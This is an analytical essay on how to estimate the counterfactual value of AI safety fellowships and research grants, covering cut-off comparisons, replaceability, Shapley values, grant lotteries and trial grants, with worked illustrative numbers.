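### Comparing applicants near the cut-off

The auditor proposed a regression discontinuity design, which formalizes Sempere's idea of comparing applicants just above a program's admission cut-off with those just below it. These applicants are about equally good, and it was partly luck who got in. Suppose that 18 months later, 75% of those just above the cut-off work full-time on AI safety, compared with 55% of those just below it. The program probably accounts for the 20-point difference.

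Applicants with higher scores would have done better anyway, so the analyst fits a line to the outcomes on each side and measures the jump where they meet the cut-off:

effect = expected outcome just above the cut-off − expected outcome just below it

This effect replaces the product of the two shares in the cost formula. With the illustrative effect of 20 percentage points and a cost of $40,800 per place, each added researcher costs $204,000. The estimate applies only to people near the cut-off, so it is more useful for a funder deciding whether to pay for 20 more places than for one deciding whether the program should exist.

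A simple comparison of the two groups would need about 85 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference, and about 325 in each to detect a 10-point difference. The full design, which involves fitting the lines, needs roughly three times as many. According to *MATS fellow selection*, about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 program, and MATS made around 120 offers and put 63 people on a waiting list. If 40 people on each side of the cutoff count as close to it, MATS could detect a 20-point difference with two cohorts of that size by simple comparison, but would need six or seven for the full design. Programs with 12 to 30 places would have to pool their data, and the result wouldn't show which programs worked.

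MATS has no single cut-off either, because each mentor ranks their own applicants. An analyst would have to compare applicants by how far they ranked from each mentor's last offer. But if the unsigned analysis is right, the rankings near those cut-offs are very noisy, as the design requires. Application data explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings across three cohorts.

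Rejected applicants may also join another fellowship. The comparison would then measure MATS against the next-best program, making it look less useful than it would against no program.

Several people objected that the design misses the participants who matter most. Someone who had worked with ML4Good said that a cohort of 15 is mostly run for its best three, who often have more impact than the other 12 combined. None of those three would be near the cut-off. The auditor replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to reach the field on their own, so the program may change less for them.

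Both points can be true, and which matters more depends on the numbers. Suppose a star does ten times as much good as a marginal participant but has only a 10% chance of needing the program. The expected gain from admitting the star is then 1.0 marginal careers, compared with 0.5 for a marginal participant who has a 50% chance of needing it. In this example, the program does more for the star, even though the star probably doesn't need it, and the design would not detect this.

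Evidence from ordinary job training suggests that a study without randomization can work well, given enough data. *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (Chetty, Fogel and colleagues, 2026) used US tax records to predict what trainees would have earned without training. Its estimates were checked against 37 randomized trials and had errors about as small as those of the trials. (Chetty leads an organization that uses these methods to invest in training programs.) AI safety has no equivalent of 26 years of tax records for every American adult. The study also found that the same program's effect varied substantially between places and years, so even a good estimate for MATS in 2023 might not hold in 2026.

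### Urgency, mentors and private evaluations

Another commenter suggested going further and choosing one MATS cohort partly by lottery. Kidd replied that the field may have only a few years left before AGI, so every cohort matters, and that assigning weaker fellows to the best mentors would waste the mentors' time. MATS also can't make its volunteer mentors accept anybody. The most valuable results, such as new organizations, take 6 to 18 months to appear.

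These are reasonable objections to a lottery, although a mentor who can't choose between two applicants would lose little by tossing a coin. They apply much less to looking up what happened to people who applied in 2023 or 2024. That study would take none of the mentors' time and wouldn't affect who gets a place, and the 18 months have already passed. MATS would need a legal basis for using old applications, and it should publish the analysis plan first so that it can't quietly drop an unflattering result.

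The answer could change funding decisions, although Kidd also doubted that it would change much. If the effect at the cut-off were only 5 points, an added researcher would cost $816,000, and a funder would have good reason to stop paying for expansion. MATS has just expanded from two fellowships a year to three.

Some of the evidence may already exist, since Kidd said that Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but never published them. Kidd thought that its grantmakers might judge these programs better than an outside evaluator, because judging them takes detailed knowledge of the research. That may be true, but no other funder can check the work, and grantmakers usually choose among the grants on offer, which doesn't require measuring what each program caused. Publishing the estimates behind its largest grants would take Coefficient Giving little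 effort and would help smaller funders a lot.

### Speeding people up

The cost formula leaves out the benefit of helping someone become a researcher sooner if they would have become one anyway. In a reply to Holton and Yagudin, Kidd argued that this speedup is a large part of what MATS does. Many fellows might still enter the field without MATS but would take much longer to become competent, partly because experienced mentors are hard to find.

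If h is again the yearly chance that human research stops mattering, starting t years earlier adds this fraction of a career:

value of speeding someone up = 1 − (1 − h)ᵗ

If h is 20%, a one-year head start is worth 20% of an added researcher, and a six-month head start is worth about 11%. If h is 50%, a one-year head start is worth half an added researcher.

Suppose a funder pays for 100 extra places at MATS, for $4.08 million. Of these fellows, 80 enter the field, including 16 who would not have done so otherwise, and the program speeds up the other 64. Only the price of a place and the 80% come from MATS, and the rest is illustrative. Counting the head starts as fractions of a researcher, the cost per added researcher becomes:

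| Yearly chance that research stops mattering | No speeding up | Six months sooner | One year sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $255,000 | $240,000 | $228,000 |
| 20% | $255,000 | $179,000 | $142,000 |
| 50% | $255,000 | $117,000 | $85,000 |

So if AI will soon take over alignment research, a training program's main effect could be to speed people up. The funder would still pay more per useful year in the bottom row, where $85,000 buys about two years of work from each researcher, than in the top row, where $228,000 buys nearly nine.

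The evidence that MATS speeds people up this much is thin. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Others thought their publication might not have happened at all without MATS, so these shares may understate the effect. But publishing a paper six months sooner doesn't mean starting a career six months sooner. A much better measure would be to compare how long applicants on each side of the admissions cut-off took to find their first safety job. Most of the dates are on LinkedIn.

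### Screening for employers

Some defenders of the programs pointed out that choosing participants is useful in itself. An organization with few recruiters can save a lot of time by looking at the 120 people MATS picked out of 2,200. A funder could put a rough price on this by asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person without the program.

That saving is real, but it doesn't require a ten-week fellowship. A program could give strong rejected applicants a certificate saying they had passed the selection, and employers would learn much the same thing for far less than $40,800 per person.

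Screening also complicates the comparison at the cut-off. If an employer hires a fellow over an equally good applicant whom MATS narrowly rejected, just because the fellow has MATS on their résumé, the study will count that job as a benefit of the program. But the field has gained nothing, because someone just as good would have filled the job.

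## Who would have done the work or given the money anyway

Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would have done the same work or given the same money. For example, a fellow may win a job over an equally good applicant, or a donor may pay for a project that another donor was about to fund. The earlier costs per added researcher account for fellows who would have entered the field anyway, but not for the people whom fellows displace.

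### The argument and its premises

The argument's early form came from a nonprofit that gives career advice. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) restates it with a surgeon who performs 100 lifesaving operations. If the surgeon had chosen another career, someone else would probably have held the scalpel, so the surgeon's true impact is less than 100 lives. Applied to any job, the simple version has three premises:

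1. If this person turned the job down, someone else would take it.
2. That other person would do it nearly as well.
3. Nothing else of value changes, so neither of them would do anything useful in another job.

If all three hold, the hire adds only the difference between what the new researcher produces and what the runner-up would have produced. For example, if the new researcher produces 100 units of work a year and the runner-up would have produced 80, the hire adds 20 units a year.

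By 2015, 80,000 Hours no longer believed that the direct impact of taking a job is typically near zero. An employer may not find anyone else at the same salary, the top candidate is often much better than the next, and the person who misses out can do good somewhere else. 80,000 Hours apologized for having sometimes suggested otherwise, and worried that this had put people off working at high-impact organizations, including its own.

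A formula can include all of these objections:

value added = v − p × (r − e) − o

The hire adds v − p(r − e) − o, where v is what the hire produces, p is the chance that a runner-up would otherwise have filled the post, r is what the runner-up would have produced in it, e is the value of the runner-up's work elsewhere, and o is the value of the work the hire gives up to take the job. The simple version sets p to 1 and both e and o to zero. Suppose v is 100, r is 80, p is 0.7, e is 50 and o is 10. The hire then adds 100 − 0.7 × (80 − 50) − 10 = 69 units, more than three times the 20 units given by the simple version.

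### How good the runner-up is

80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) simulated pools of applicants to see how much better the best one is than the second best. If ability follows a bell curve, the gap between the two shrinks as more people apply and levels out at around 0.3 standard deviations, so losing the first choice is a minor setback.

If ability is lognormal, with a few people far ahead of the rest, the gap between the best applicant and the runner-up can grow as more people apply. A larger pool contains more good runners-up, but it is also more likely to contain one exceptional person, so someone chosen from hundreds of applicants may be very hard to replace. If ability varies less, the gap stays constant however many apply. Errors in judging applicants shrink the gap.

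A funder who pays for extra training places should compare applicants further down the list. In the lognormal simulation, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants was only a twentieth of the gap between the top two. Someone who becomes a researcher because a program expanded will usually be competing at a similar point in the ranking, where the next person is almost as good. The second premise therefore describes the marginal researcher fairly well, though it describes stars poorly.

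### Supply and demand

In an ordinary labor market, replacement is partial, not all or nothing as the first premise assumes. If one more person becomes willing to do alignment research at the going salary, there are more candidates than posts, so pay falls slightly. Employers then open some extra posts, and some other researchers leave for better-paid work.

The split between new posts and departures depends on two elasticities. The demand elasticity is the percentage by which the number of posts rises when pay falls by 1%, and the supply elasticity is the percentage by which the number of willing workers falls. This gives:

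researchers added by one more willing worker = demand elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

researchers added by one more funded post = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

With an illustrative demand elasticity of 1 and supply elasticity of 2, each 1% fall in pay creates one new post for every two people who leave. Training one more person lowers pay, so the field gains a third of a researcher on net. Funding a new post raises pay, which draws two thirds of a person into the field and closes a third of a post elsewhere.

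On these numbers, adding a researcher costs MATS $134,000 before accounting for displacement and about $400,000 after. The fraction of a researcher added by training one person and the fraction added by paying for one new post always sum to one, so a funder who does both adds a whole researcher, whatever the elasticities are.

Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* used the same fractions to argue that people exaggerate replaceability. Nobody seems to have measured the elasticities for alignment research, so the available numbers are guesses. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* suggests that one more willing worker adds between half a job and a whole one in the charity sector, because people who badly want to work for charities don't leave when pay falls. In banking or consulting, where skills transfer easily, it suggests less than half a job. In *Benjamin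 Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), Todd, who then ran 80,000 Hours, guessed an average of 0.5, which his interviewer called "suspiciously convenient".

Measuring supply elasticity may not help much either. Estimates of the elasticity facing a single hospital were 1.3 to 3.8 in one study of nurses and 0.1 in a later one. These figures are for one employer, not a whole profession, but if they applied to a profession with a demand elasticity of 1, one more willing nurse would raise the number employed by between 0.2 and 0.9.

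The formulas assume many employers, many workers of similar skill, and pay that adjusts until the number of willing workers matches the number of jobs. One extra worker usually doesn't affect pay, but occasionally one more applicant leads an employer to change its plans. If a thousand extra workers would create 333 jobs, each creates a third of a job on average.

### Fixed posts and fixed budgets

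In Britain, the number of training positions for barristers is close to fixed, so another willing candidate doesn't increase the number of barristers. At the other extreme, according to Kuhn, the trading firm Jane Street hires everyone it finds who is good enough, so one more qualified person means one more employee.

A nonprofit with a fixed payroll can employ about 1% more people if salaries fall by 1%, which is a demand elasticity of 1. But if its salaries are also fixed, so is the number of people it can employ, and training more researchers doesn't increase that number.

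| Situation | One more trained person adds | One more funded post adds |
|---|---|---|
| Pay adjusts (illustrative elasticities of 1 and 2) | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Fixed posts and pay, qualified people waiting | 0 | 1 |
| Money for everyone good enough, posts unfilled | 1 | 0 |

The table leaves out differences in how good researchers are. Even if the number of posts is fixed, a graduate who is 20% better than the person they displace adds the equivalent of a fifth of a researcher.

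The situation in the last row may be temporary. A commenter on Kuhn's post asked how a firm like Jane Street sets its threshold. As more people enter a sector, the work left for the next one becomes less valuable, and employers raise their thresholds. If a research fund's budget is fixed, a strong new applicant displaces a weaker one, even though the fund can look like a threshold employer because it pays everyone above a certain standard. When the Long-Term Future Fund was short of money in 2023, a new grantee probably displaced someone, but that is less likely now.

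### Which posts are hard to fill

AI safety has many applicants and unfilled posts at the same time. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of material on hiring, found that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and that some still fill fewer places than they could. Many openings for generalists seem to attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom the employer considers good enough.

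The shortages are mostly of experienced people:

- The review found research managers, heads of operations and chiefs of staff particularly scarce, and demand for information security skills strong.
- Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, reported trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI.
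- BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* found that employers mainly lacked people who care about AI risk and can lead work on their own.

The shortage of senior people to supervise juniors also came up in 23 interviews that MATS held in late 2025. MATS mostly trains juniors, so this finding goes against its interests and deserves some weight. Some larger organizations had the capacity to grow, but internal headcount limits prevented it. At the AI companies, the engineers who build safety methods into products mostly come from existing staff, so outside training does little to fill those jobs.

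For a junior researcher, then, the fixed-posts row of the table is probably closest to the truth. For a research manager, even an estimate of one whole added researcher may be too low, because the formulas treat workers as interchangeable. For example, if a new manager could supervise four juniors who would otherwise leave the field, hiring that manager would add five people.

Funders may be able to fill some of these gaps without a fellowship. Several of the people Barnes surveyed said that someone with one to three years of relevant experience could be ready for a job outside technical research after a short course. An experienced operations manager who takes such a course could be much better value for a funder than another junior researcher.

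This evidence is limited, partly because employers who can't fill a post at the salary on offer might fill it at a higher one. The review also relies heavily on a few vocal sources, mainly MATS and Coefficient Giving's grantmakers, and found almost no current public information about hiring at policy organizations.

### Where the displaced person goes

People who miss out on one job often take another, which displaces someone else. Suppose, for illustration, that a new researcher who produces 100 units takes a post from someone who would have produced 80 in it. That person takes a post from someone who produces 65, who takes one from someone who produces 50, who leaves the field. If the posts are equally important, the gains along the chain are:

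(100 − 80) + (80 − 65) + (65 − 50) = 100 − 50 = 50

The field gains the difference in value between the newcomer and the last person pushed out. A funder who compared the newcomer only with the runner-up would get 20, when the actual gain is 50. If the chain ends at a post that would otherwise have stayed empty, nobody leaves the field and it gains the full 100.

In Koehler and colleagues, Todd argues that whether or not somebody else would have taken the job, the effects partly offset each other. If nobody would have, the hire adds everything they do in it, and if somebody would have, that person is now free to do something else. Koehler objects that freeing that person does little good if good posts have run out. Todd replies that displaced people could still earn money and donate part of it, though that may do much less good than the job would have.

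*Replaceability with differing priorities* points out that someone who takes a job another person would have filled may mostly be advancing the displaced person's priorities. If the runner-up for a safety job goes into pandemic prevention, the world may be better off, but a funder that cares only about AI risk gains little. The runner-up might also join a team that makes AI models more powerful, which a safety funder could count as a harm. If e in the earlier formula were −20 instead of 50, the hire's value would fall from 69 to 20.

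The new researcher may also have left useful work. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, people who run university AI safety groups are natural hires for organizations that bring others into the field, but most want to be researchers, partly because research pays better. When a fellowship turns one of them into a researcher, the field may lose everyone that person would have recruited. The usual evidence is what fellows say they would have done otherwise, which is weak evidence.

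### When another donor would have paid

Money can be replaceable in the same way. Suppose a project is worth V, there is a chance q that another donor would have paid for it, and that donor's money otherwise buys something worth W. Then:

value added = V − q × (V − W)

In an illustrative case, a project is worth 10 units and there is an 80% chance that another donor would have funded it anyway. If the grant frees that donor to spend the money on something worth 6 units, it adds 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8 units on average. It adds only 2 if the other donor would leave the money in a bank account, and the full 10 if they would spend it on something equally good. So a funder needs to know what the other donor would do with the money as well as how likely that donor was to give it.

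In AI safety, the other donor is usually Coefficient Giving. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, its positioning keeps it from funding whole groups of projects. For those projects q may be close to zero, in which case a small donor would do better to fund one worth 7 units than the project worth 10 in the example. The donor should find out why Coefficient Giving isn't funding a project, though, because one that its grantmakers examined and disliked may be bad. When a small donor pays for something Coefficient Giving would have funded, the money this frees may also sit unused for a while, because its grantmakers are already stretched.

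A grant can also draw in money from other donors. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives an example in which the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bed nets and the Gates Foundation adds $400,000 as a result. The Gates money would otherwise have gone to something half as useful. The Against Malaria Foundation's counterfactual impact is therefore worth $1.2 million of bed nets, and the Gates Foundation's is worth $400,000. These add up to $1.6 million, although the two spent only $1.4 million.

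### Sharing the credit

Individual counterfactual impacts don't have to add up to the total impact. If a result worth 100 needs two funders, each has a counterfactual impact of 100, because the result wouldn't happen if either withdrew. Each might then pay up to 100. If each paid 80, they would spend 160 on a result worth 100.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the total instead. It imagines the contributors joining one at a time, records what each adds on arrival, and averages over every possible order:

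Shapley value = average, over all orders of joining, of (total with the contributor − total just before they joined)

The funder who arrives first adds nothing and the one who arrives second adds 100, so each averages 50 over the two possible orders. In the bed net example, the charity adds $1 million if it comes first and $1.2 million if it comes second, for an average of $1.1 million. The Gates Foundation gets credit for the other $300,000.

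The same method can divide credit between employers and workers. Sempere imagines one post worth 100 units and seven qualified applicants with nothing else to do. Each applicant's counterfactual impact is zero. The employer's Shapley value is 87.5, since it adds 100 units unless it joins before all seven applicants, and each applicant's is about 1.8. (Sempere gives 85.7 and 2.4, the values for six applicants.) In a field with many qualified applicants for each job, most of the credit for a researcher's work belongs to whoever created the job.

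Sempere argues that donors should also use Shapley values to decide what to fund. Suppose two donors have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project worth 15 units, or each can fund a separate one worth 10. If both back the joint project, each has a counterfactual impact of 15 and so has no reason to switch, although the separate projects would produce 20 in total. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 in the joint project and 10 in a separate one, so donors who used Shapley values would choose the separate projects.

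But if one donor has already paid and can't get the money back, the other donor's $1,000 adds 15 units to the joint project and only 10 elsewhere. Following Shapley values would then waste 5 units. Shapley values also mislead when another funder is nearly certain to pay. If either of two funders could produce a result worth 30 alone, each gets a Shapley value of 15, which is higher than the value of an unfunded project worth 10. But if the other funder is 99% likely to pay, contributing adds only about 0.3, unless the other funder spends the freed money on something good.

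The answer also depends on who counts as a contributor. In another of Sempere's examples, a charity sends vaccination reminders and an Indian state provides the vaccines. The reminders work equally well however the contributors are counted, but the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one contributor and only about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies that are all necessary.

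So a funder choosing its next grant should use counterfactual impact, given what others have already committed and are likely to do. Funders who haven't committed yet should talk to each other and compare their joint options as if they were one funder. In the two-donor example, they wouldn't need a Shapley value to see that 20 is more than 15. Shapley values are more useful afterwards, for comparing track records or adding up what several organizations achieved together.

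In the earlier case, a research grant pays for a safety test and a policy grant gets the test written into law. If the two grants together lower risk by 0.1 basis points and neither would have achieved anything alone, each funder should claim 0.05 in its annual report. But if the test already exists and no law requires it yet, a funder considering the policy grant should count the full 0.1.

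## What research grants buy

A research grant usually goes to someone who already works on AI safety, so it rarely adds a person to the field. It can buy more work from that person, work on a different topic, or evidence about whether the person is good enough to keep funding. A single grant may buy all three, but the one the funder wants most should determine whom it pays and for how long.

Most of the causal evidence on the effects of research grants comes from academic science, especially medicine, where public funders have scored applications for decades. No AI safety funder seems to have compared the applicants it funded with those it narrowly turned down.

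### More work from the same people

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main public funder of medical research in the United States. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, studied everyone who applied for its standard research grant between 1980 and 2000. Among applicants near the cut-off, those who were turned down published about 14 papers over the next five years, and winning a grant of about $1.7 million led to one more, an increase of 7%.

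Many unsuccessful applicants probably found money elsewhere, so an extra paper likely cost less than $1.7 million. If they raised $1.2 million from other sources, for example, the winners had only $500,000 more to spend, and that is what the extra paper cost.

Later studies have found effects between zero and modest. *Research Grants and Independent Scientific Contributions* (Bajgar and Karapetyan, 2025) found that Czech medical grants added about two papers over five years, an increase of 17%. Nearly all the gain was in papers where the grant holder was first or last author, which rose by 40%. In medicine those positions usually go to the people who led the work, so a count of all papers would miss much of the grants' effect. But *The Long-Term Causal Effects of Winning an ERC Grant* (2023) compared applicants near the cut-off for European Research Council grants and found no significant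 effect on the quantity or quality of their publications. More money doesn't seem to improve the average paper either. *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output* (2022) found that better-funded NIH labs published more papers, with about the same citation score per paper.

The cleanest test comes from New Zealand, where the Health Research Council has awarded some grants by lottery since 2013. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) followed 88 researchers who had won or lost the draw. The winners published 0.95 times as many papers as the losers, with a plausible range of 0.67 to 1.39. That range is too wide to rule out much, and it doesn't rule out the Czech result. A lottery would need roughly 1,000 researchers to detect a 17% effect reliably.

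A professor who loses a grant still has a salary, a lab and colleagues. An independent safety researcher may have none of these and might take a software job instead, so the same grant could change far more. The cost of what it adds is:

cost per added year of safety work = cost of a year / share of that year's work that would not have happened otherwise

Computing now makes up much of the cost of a year of research. At the rates MATS pays its autumn fellows, a full year costs $156,000, including $96,000 for computing. That total is about twice what the Long-Term Future Fund typically paid. Running five AI agents for 2,000 hours each, at the $4 an hour that agents cost in the August experiments, would cost another $40,000 before paying for any GPUs.

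A grant of $156,000 a year costs $156,000 per added year of research if the recipient would otherwise have left the field. If half of the work would have happened anyway, each added year costs $312,000. If safety researchers were like Jacob and Lefgren's NIH applicants, for whom the grant accounted for about one paper in 15, each added year would cost $2.4 million. A safety funder could narrow this range by tracing what its rejected applicants did next, as MATS could with its own.

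### Long grants that tolerate failure

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He took the money and spent nearly all of it on the third. Four years later the reviewers wrote that they were glad he hadn't followed their advice, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

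The anecdote is weak evidence because people rarely tell stories about scientists who ignored their reviewers and got nowhere. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2009), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso looked for better evidence at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. The institute appointed scientists for five years, reviewed them leniently the first time, let them change direction freely, and kept paying them for two years if it decided to drop them. The usual NIH grant lasted three to five years and paid for a specified project.

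The institute's scientists published 39% more papers, and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%, than similar NIH-funded scientists who had won early-career prizes. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. Such papers should have become rarer if the institute had simply picked rising stars, so the scientists were probably taking more risks.

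The institute still chose scientists who already had strong records, and it gave them prestige and generous funding as well as time. Azoulay and colleagues tried to separate these effects but had no random assignment, so nobody can say how much of the 96% came from the length of the appointment. For a safety funder, the result supports giving five years of money to a few proven researchers, but it provides little evidence about whether to do the same for a recent graduate.

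### Changing what people work on

A funder could also pay a machine learning professor to work on safety. In medicine, at least, getting scientists to change topics is expensive. Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, studied NIH competitions that set aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumors in children. Unrelated budget limits gave some applicants a better chance of winning than others with equally good proposals. Winners published more, and their papers moved toward the topic, but both changes faded after four to five years.

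Myers then used scientists' decisions about which competitions to enter to estimate how much funding it takes to change what they work on. A scientist would need to expect about $4 million in funding before changing their work by 30%, a shift that is common in the data. That money also pays for research, so only part of it is the cost of switching. The published version, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020), adds that targeted grants seem to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra expense.

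Given Myers's prices, CAIS's guess that a $65,000 contest would shift 2% of the entrants' research seems optimistic, though people who enter a contest may already be close to switching. Fading reduces the value of the shift less than it might seem, because at CAIS's 20% discount rate, a change that lasts four and a half years is worth 63% as much as a permanent one.

Machine learning researchers can study a new problem on the same computers, so getting them to switch topics probably costs less than it does for medical scientists. Students cost even less, since they have little invested in their old topic. Myers points out that almost no large funder pays scientists just to change direction, without also expecting papers. A safety funder could try this by paying a semester's salary to an academic who wants to read the safety literature and run a few experiments.

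### How well reviewers predict results

A grant works as a test only if the funder can judge research. The largest study of reviewers' accuracy covers 137,215 NIH grants awarded from 1980 to 2008. Among grants awarded in the same field and year to applicants with similar records, those scored one standard deviation worse had 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer papers. So the reviewers saw something in the proposals that the applicants' CVs didn't show.

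Reviewers' scores predicted little of the variation between grants, however. The average grant led to 291 citations, so a 15% difference is about 44 citations, less than a tenth of the standard deviation across grants, which was 574. But the study covers only funded grants, most of which had scored well, so reviewers may be better at spotting bad proposals than these numbers suggest.

A stimulus package let the NIH fund projects it would normally have rejected, which made it possible to compare them with the projects it normally funds. *Project Selection in NIH*, by Park, Lee and Kim, found that the normally funded projects produced more papers, with more impact. Most of the difference came from observable factors, such as the research team's characteristics. Clancy notes in *What does peer review know?* that the gap is not enormous, even though the comparison includes the highest-rated proposals.

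Reviewers have very little basis for choosing between applications near the cut-off. *基金申请书难分高下，多国采用“抽签”打破评审僵局* (冯, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Nature*, describes a 2018 study in which 43 reviewers scored the same 25 applications and hardly agreed. In *Reply to “Funding by Lottery”*, Casadevall and Fang (2016) call experts "little better than a random selection process" at predicting which proposals will succeed. Given the NIH data, that is too strong for the top-ranked proposals, but about right for those in the middle.

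Bertolotti, Myers and Tham estimate that science budgets would have to rise by about 40% to match what a better division of the existing money could achieve. They also find that the gap between the funding a researcher has and the funding they should have is often hard to predict, so no one has a reliable way to achieve that gain.

### Misleading signs of success

Funders can be misled if they judge their choices by whether grantees later win other grants, because winning one grant can help a scientist win more. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared Dutch scientists who narrowly won a €250,000 early-career grant with those who narrowly missed it. Over the next eight years, the winners raised €180,000 more in other grants, and 26% of them won a mid-career grant, against 10% of the losers. Yet the early-career grant caused no jump in the winners'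 papers or citations.

Part of the gap arose because more losers gave up applying. Only 40% of them applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59% of the winners. A calculation from these figures suggests that the winners' higher application rate explains between a third and a half of their advantage.

The effect may be much smaller elsewhere. In *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison across 14 programs in Europe and North America. Near the cut-off, 20% of winners and 18% of losers won later funding, a difference that could be due to chance. But when they modeled all 109,624 applications, they found a clear effect, mainly because winners kept applying.

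A grantee's second grant from another funder is poor evidence that a safety funder chose well with the first, because the grantee may just have kept applying. The safety funder should read the grantee's work instead. It should also tell good applicants when they narrowly missed, as Bol and colleagues suggest, since an email takes little effort and may keep someone in the field.

### Drawing lots in the middle

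If reviewers can't rank the applications in the middle of the list, a funder can choose among them by lottery. The Swiss National Science Foundation has done this since 2022. Its statistical model gives each application a range of possible ranks, and if that range crosses the funding line, the panel can decide by lottery. New Zealand enters every application that passes review into a lottery for grants of NZ$150,000 (about US$87,000).

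The British Academy uses a similar lottery for small grants in the humanities and social sciences. Applications have risen by about 70% since it started, and around 60% still pass the quality check, so the lottery doesn't seem to have attracted a flood of bad proposals. But more applications also mean worse odds for each applicant if the budget is fixed, and more proposals to read. A Hamburg foundation draws lots before anyone writes a full application, which cut the estimated cost of review by 68%, according to 虎嗅网's *为什么越来越多科研基金，开始用抽签决定谁拿经费？* (2026).

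The same article reports the objection that a project's value depends on how it fits with existing methods and problems, which a lottery, unlike an expert, can't take into account. In a field as small as AI safety, a lottery could easily fund three people to do nearly the same thing, though a funder could remove duplicates before the draw. Public funders also find it hard to tell taxpayers that their money is awarded by chance, a problem private foundations don't have.

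The best reason for a safety funder to use a lottery is to learn what its grants do. Kidd's worry about wasting mentors' time hardly applies to a fund that pays independent researchers and draws lots only among applicants it can't tell apart. About 170 borderline applicants would be enough to detect a 20-percentage-point difference between funded and unfunded applicants in the share still working on safety 18 months later. Detecting a difference in the number of papers they write would take far too many applicants.

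### The marginal grant

The Long-Term Future Fund has described a grant near its usual bar. A student or recent graduate of a top university asks for six to twelve months of pay to do independent research. The applicant's mentor, a fairly prominent safety researcher, is excited about the project, but the fund's managers and advisers aren't. The applicant has shown interest in the field and some above-average ability, but nothing exceptional.

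In 2023, one of the fund's managers thought such grants were well below the fund's bar, which was high at the time because money was short. Over a longer period, the manager expected the field's marginal grant to be only a bit better than these. The field now has about three times as much money, so grants like these are probably worth funding again.

The manager also said that the main benefit of many such grants is the chance that the person turns out to be surprisingly good at alignment research, rather than the project itself. If the manager is right, the funder is mostly paying for a trial and should judge the grant by what it learns.

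### What a trial is worth

Suppose a trial costs $80,000, which buys about six months at MATS's rates for living costs and computing. One person in twenty turns out to be very good and would go on to do work worth $5 million. Twenty trials cost $1.6 million, so that is the average price of finding such a person. It is only an average, and there is a 36% chance that twenty trials find nobody. (The one in twenty is illustrative, and so is the $5 million, although it falls within one fund manager's range for a researcher.)

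The good researcher still needs paying. At $156,000 a year for the 4.5 useful years that a ten-year career is worth at a 20% discount rate, that costs about $700,000, which leaves $4.3 million. If the funder always recognizes the right person, each trial has an expected value of:

1/20 × $4.3 million − $80,000 = $135,000

The trial breaks even when only one person in 54 is that good. The gain comes entirely from the funder being able to stop paying. Funding all twenty for their whole careers would lose an average of $450,000 per person.

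Real funders make mistakes, and mistakes are expensive here because there are 19 ordinary researchers for every very good one. With mistakes, the formula becomes:

value of a trial = p × s × (V − C) − (1 − p) × f × C − k

Here p is the share of people who are very good, s is the chance that the funder recognizes one, f is the chance that it wrongly renews someone else, V is the value of a very good person's further work, C is the cost of that work, and k is the cost of the trial. For simplicity, the formula omits the value of anyone else's work and of the trial itself.

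| What the funder does after the trial (illustrative) | Value per trial |
|---|---|
| Renews exactly the right people | $135,000 |
| Recognizes 70% of them, wrongly renews 10% of the others | $4,000 |
| The same, but drops the others after one more year | $56,000 |
| Recognizes 70%, wrongly renews 20% of the others | −$63,000 |

With a 10% error rate, almost three quarters of the funder's renewals are mistakes, and nearly all of the value is lost. A grantmaker should be able to judge someone better from six months of work than from a proposal, but the evidence on reviewers gives no reason to expect near-perfect judgment. The value also falls if someone else would have found the same people. If half of them would have ended up in safety jobs anyway, the value drops from $135,000 to about $28,000, even for a funder who makes no errors.

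A MATS place, at $40,800, can be a cheaper trial. A mentor who has watched someone work for ten weeks can probably judge them better than a grantmaker reading a final report.

Checking again after another year helps in the table, but the formula leaves out how it affects researchers' choice of projects. A researcher who needs a renewal in six months will choose a project that shows results in five. Azoulay and colleagues draw on a model in which a funder gets more exploration by promising not to drop people after early failures, even when dropping them would later be efficient. A sensible compromise is a short trial with a strict decision at the end, followed by several years of secure funding for the few who pass.

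That decision should also come quickly. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) studied labs that relied on a single NIH grant. When funding stopped for more than 30 days, the chance that a lab employee would be left without a job in the United States rose by 3 percentage points, or 40%. If a late renewal adds the same 3 points to the chance of losing someone whose work is worth $5 million, the delay costs $150,000, nearly twice the price of the trial used to find them.

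## How unequal researchers are, and whether funders can tell

In the trial-grant example, nearly all the value came from the one person in twenty whose further work was worth $5 million. The example holds only if the best researchers are many times better than typical ones and a funder can recognize them early. There is decent evidence that researchers differ a lot, although the size of the gap depends on what counts as output. The evidence that anyone can spot the best in advance is much weaker.

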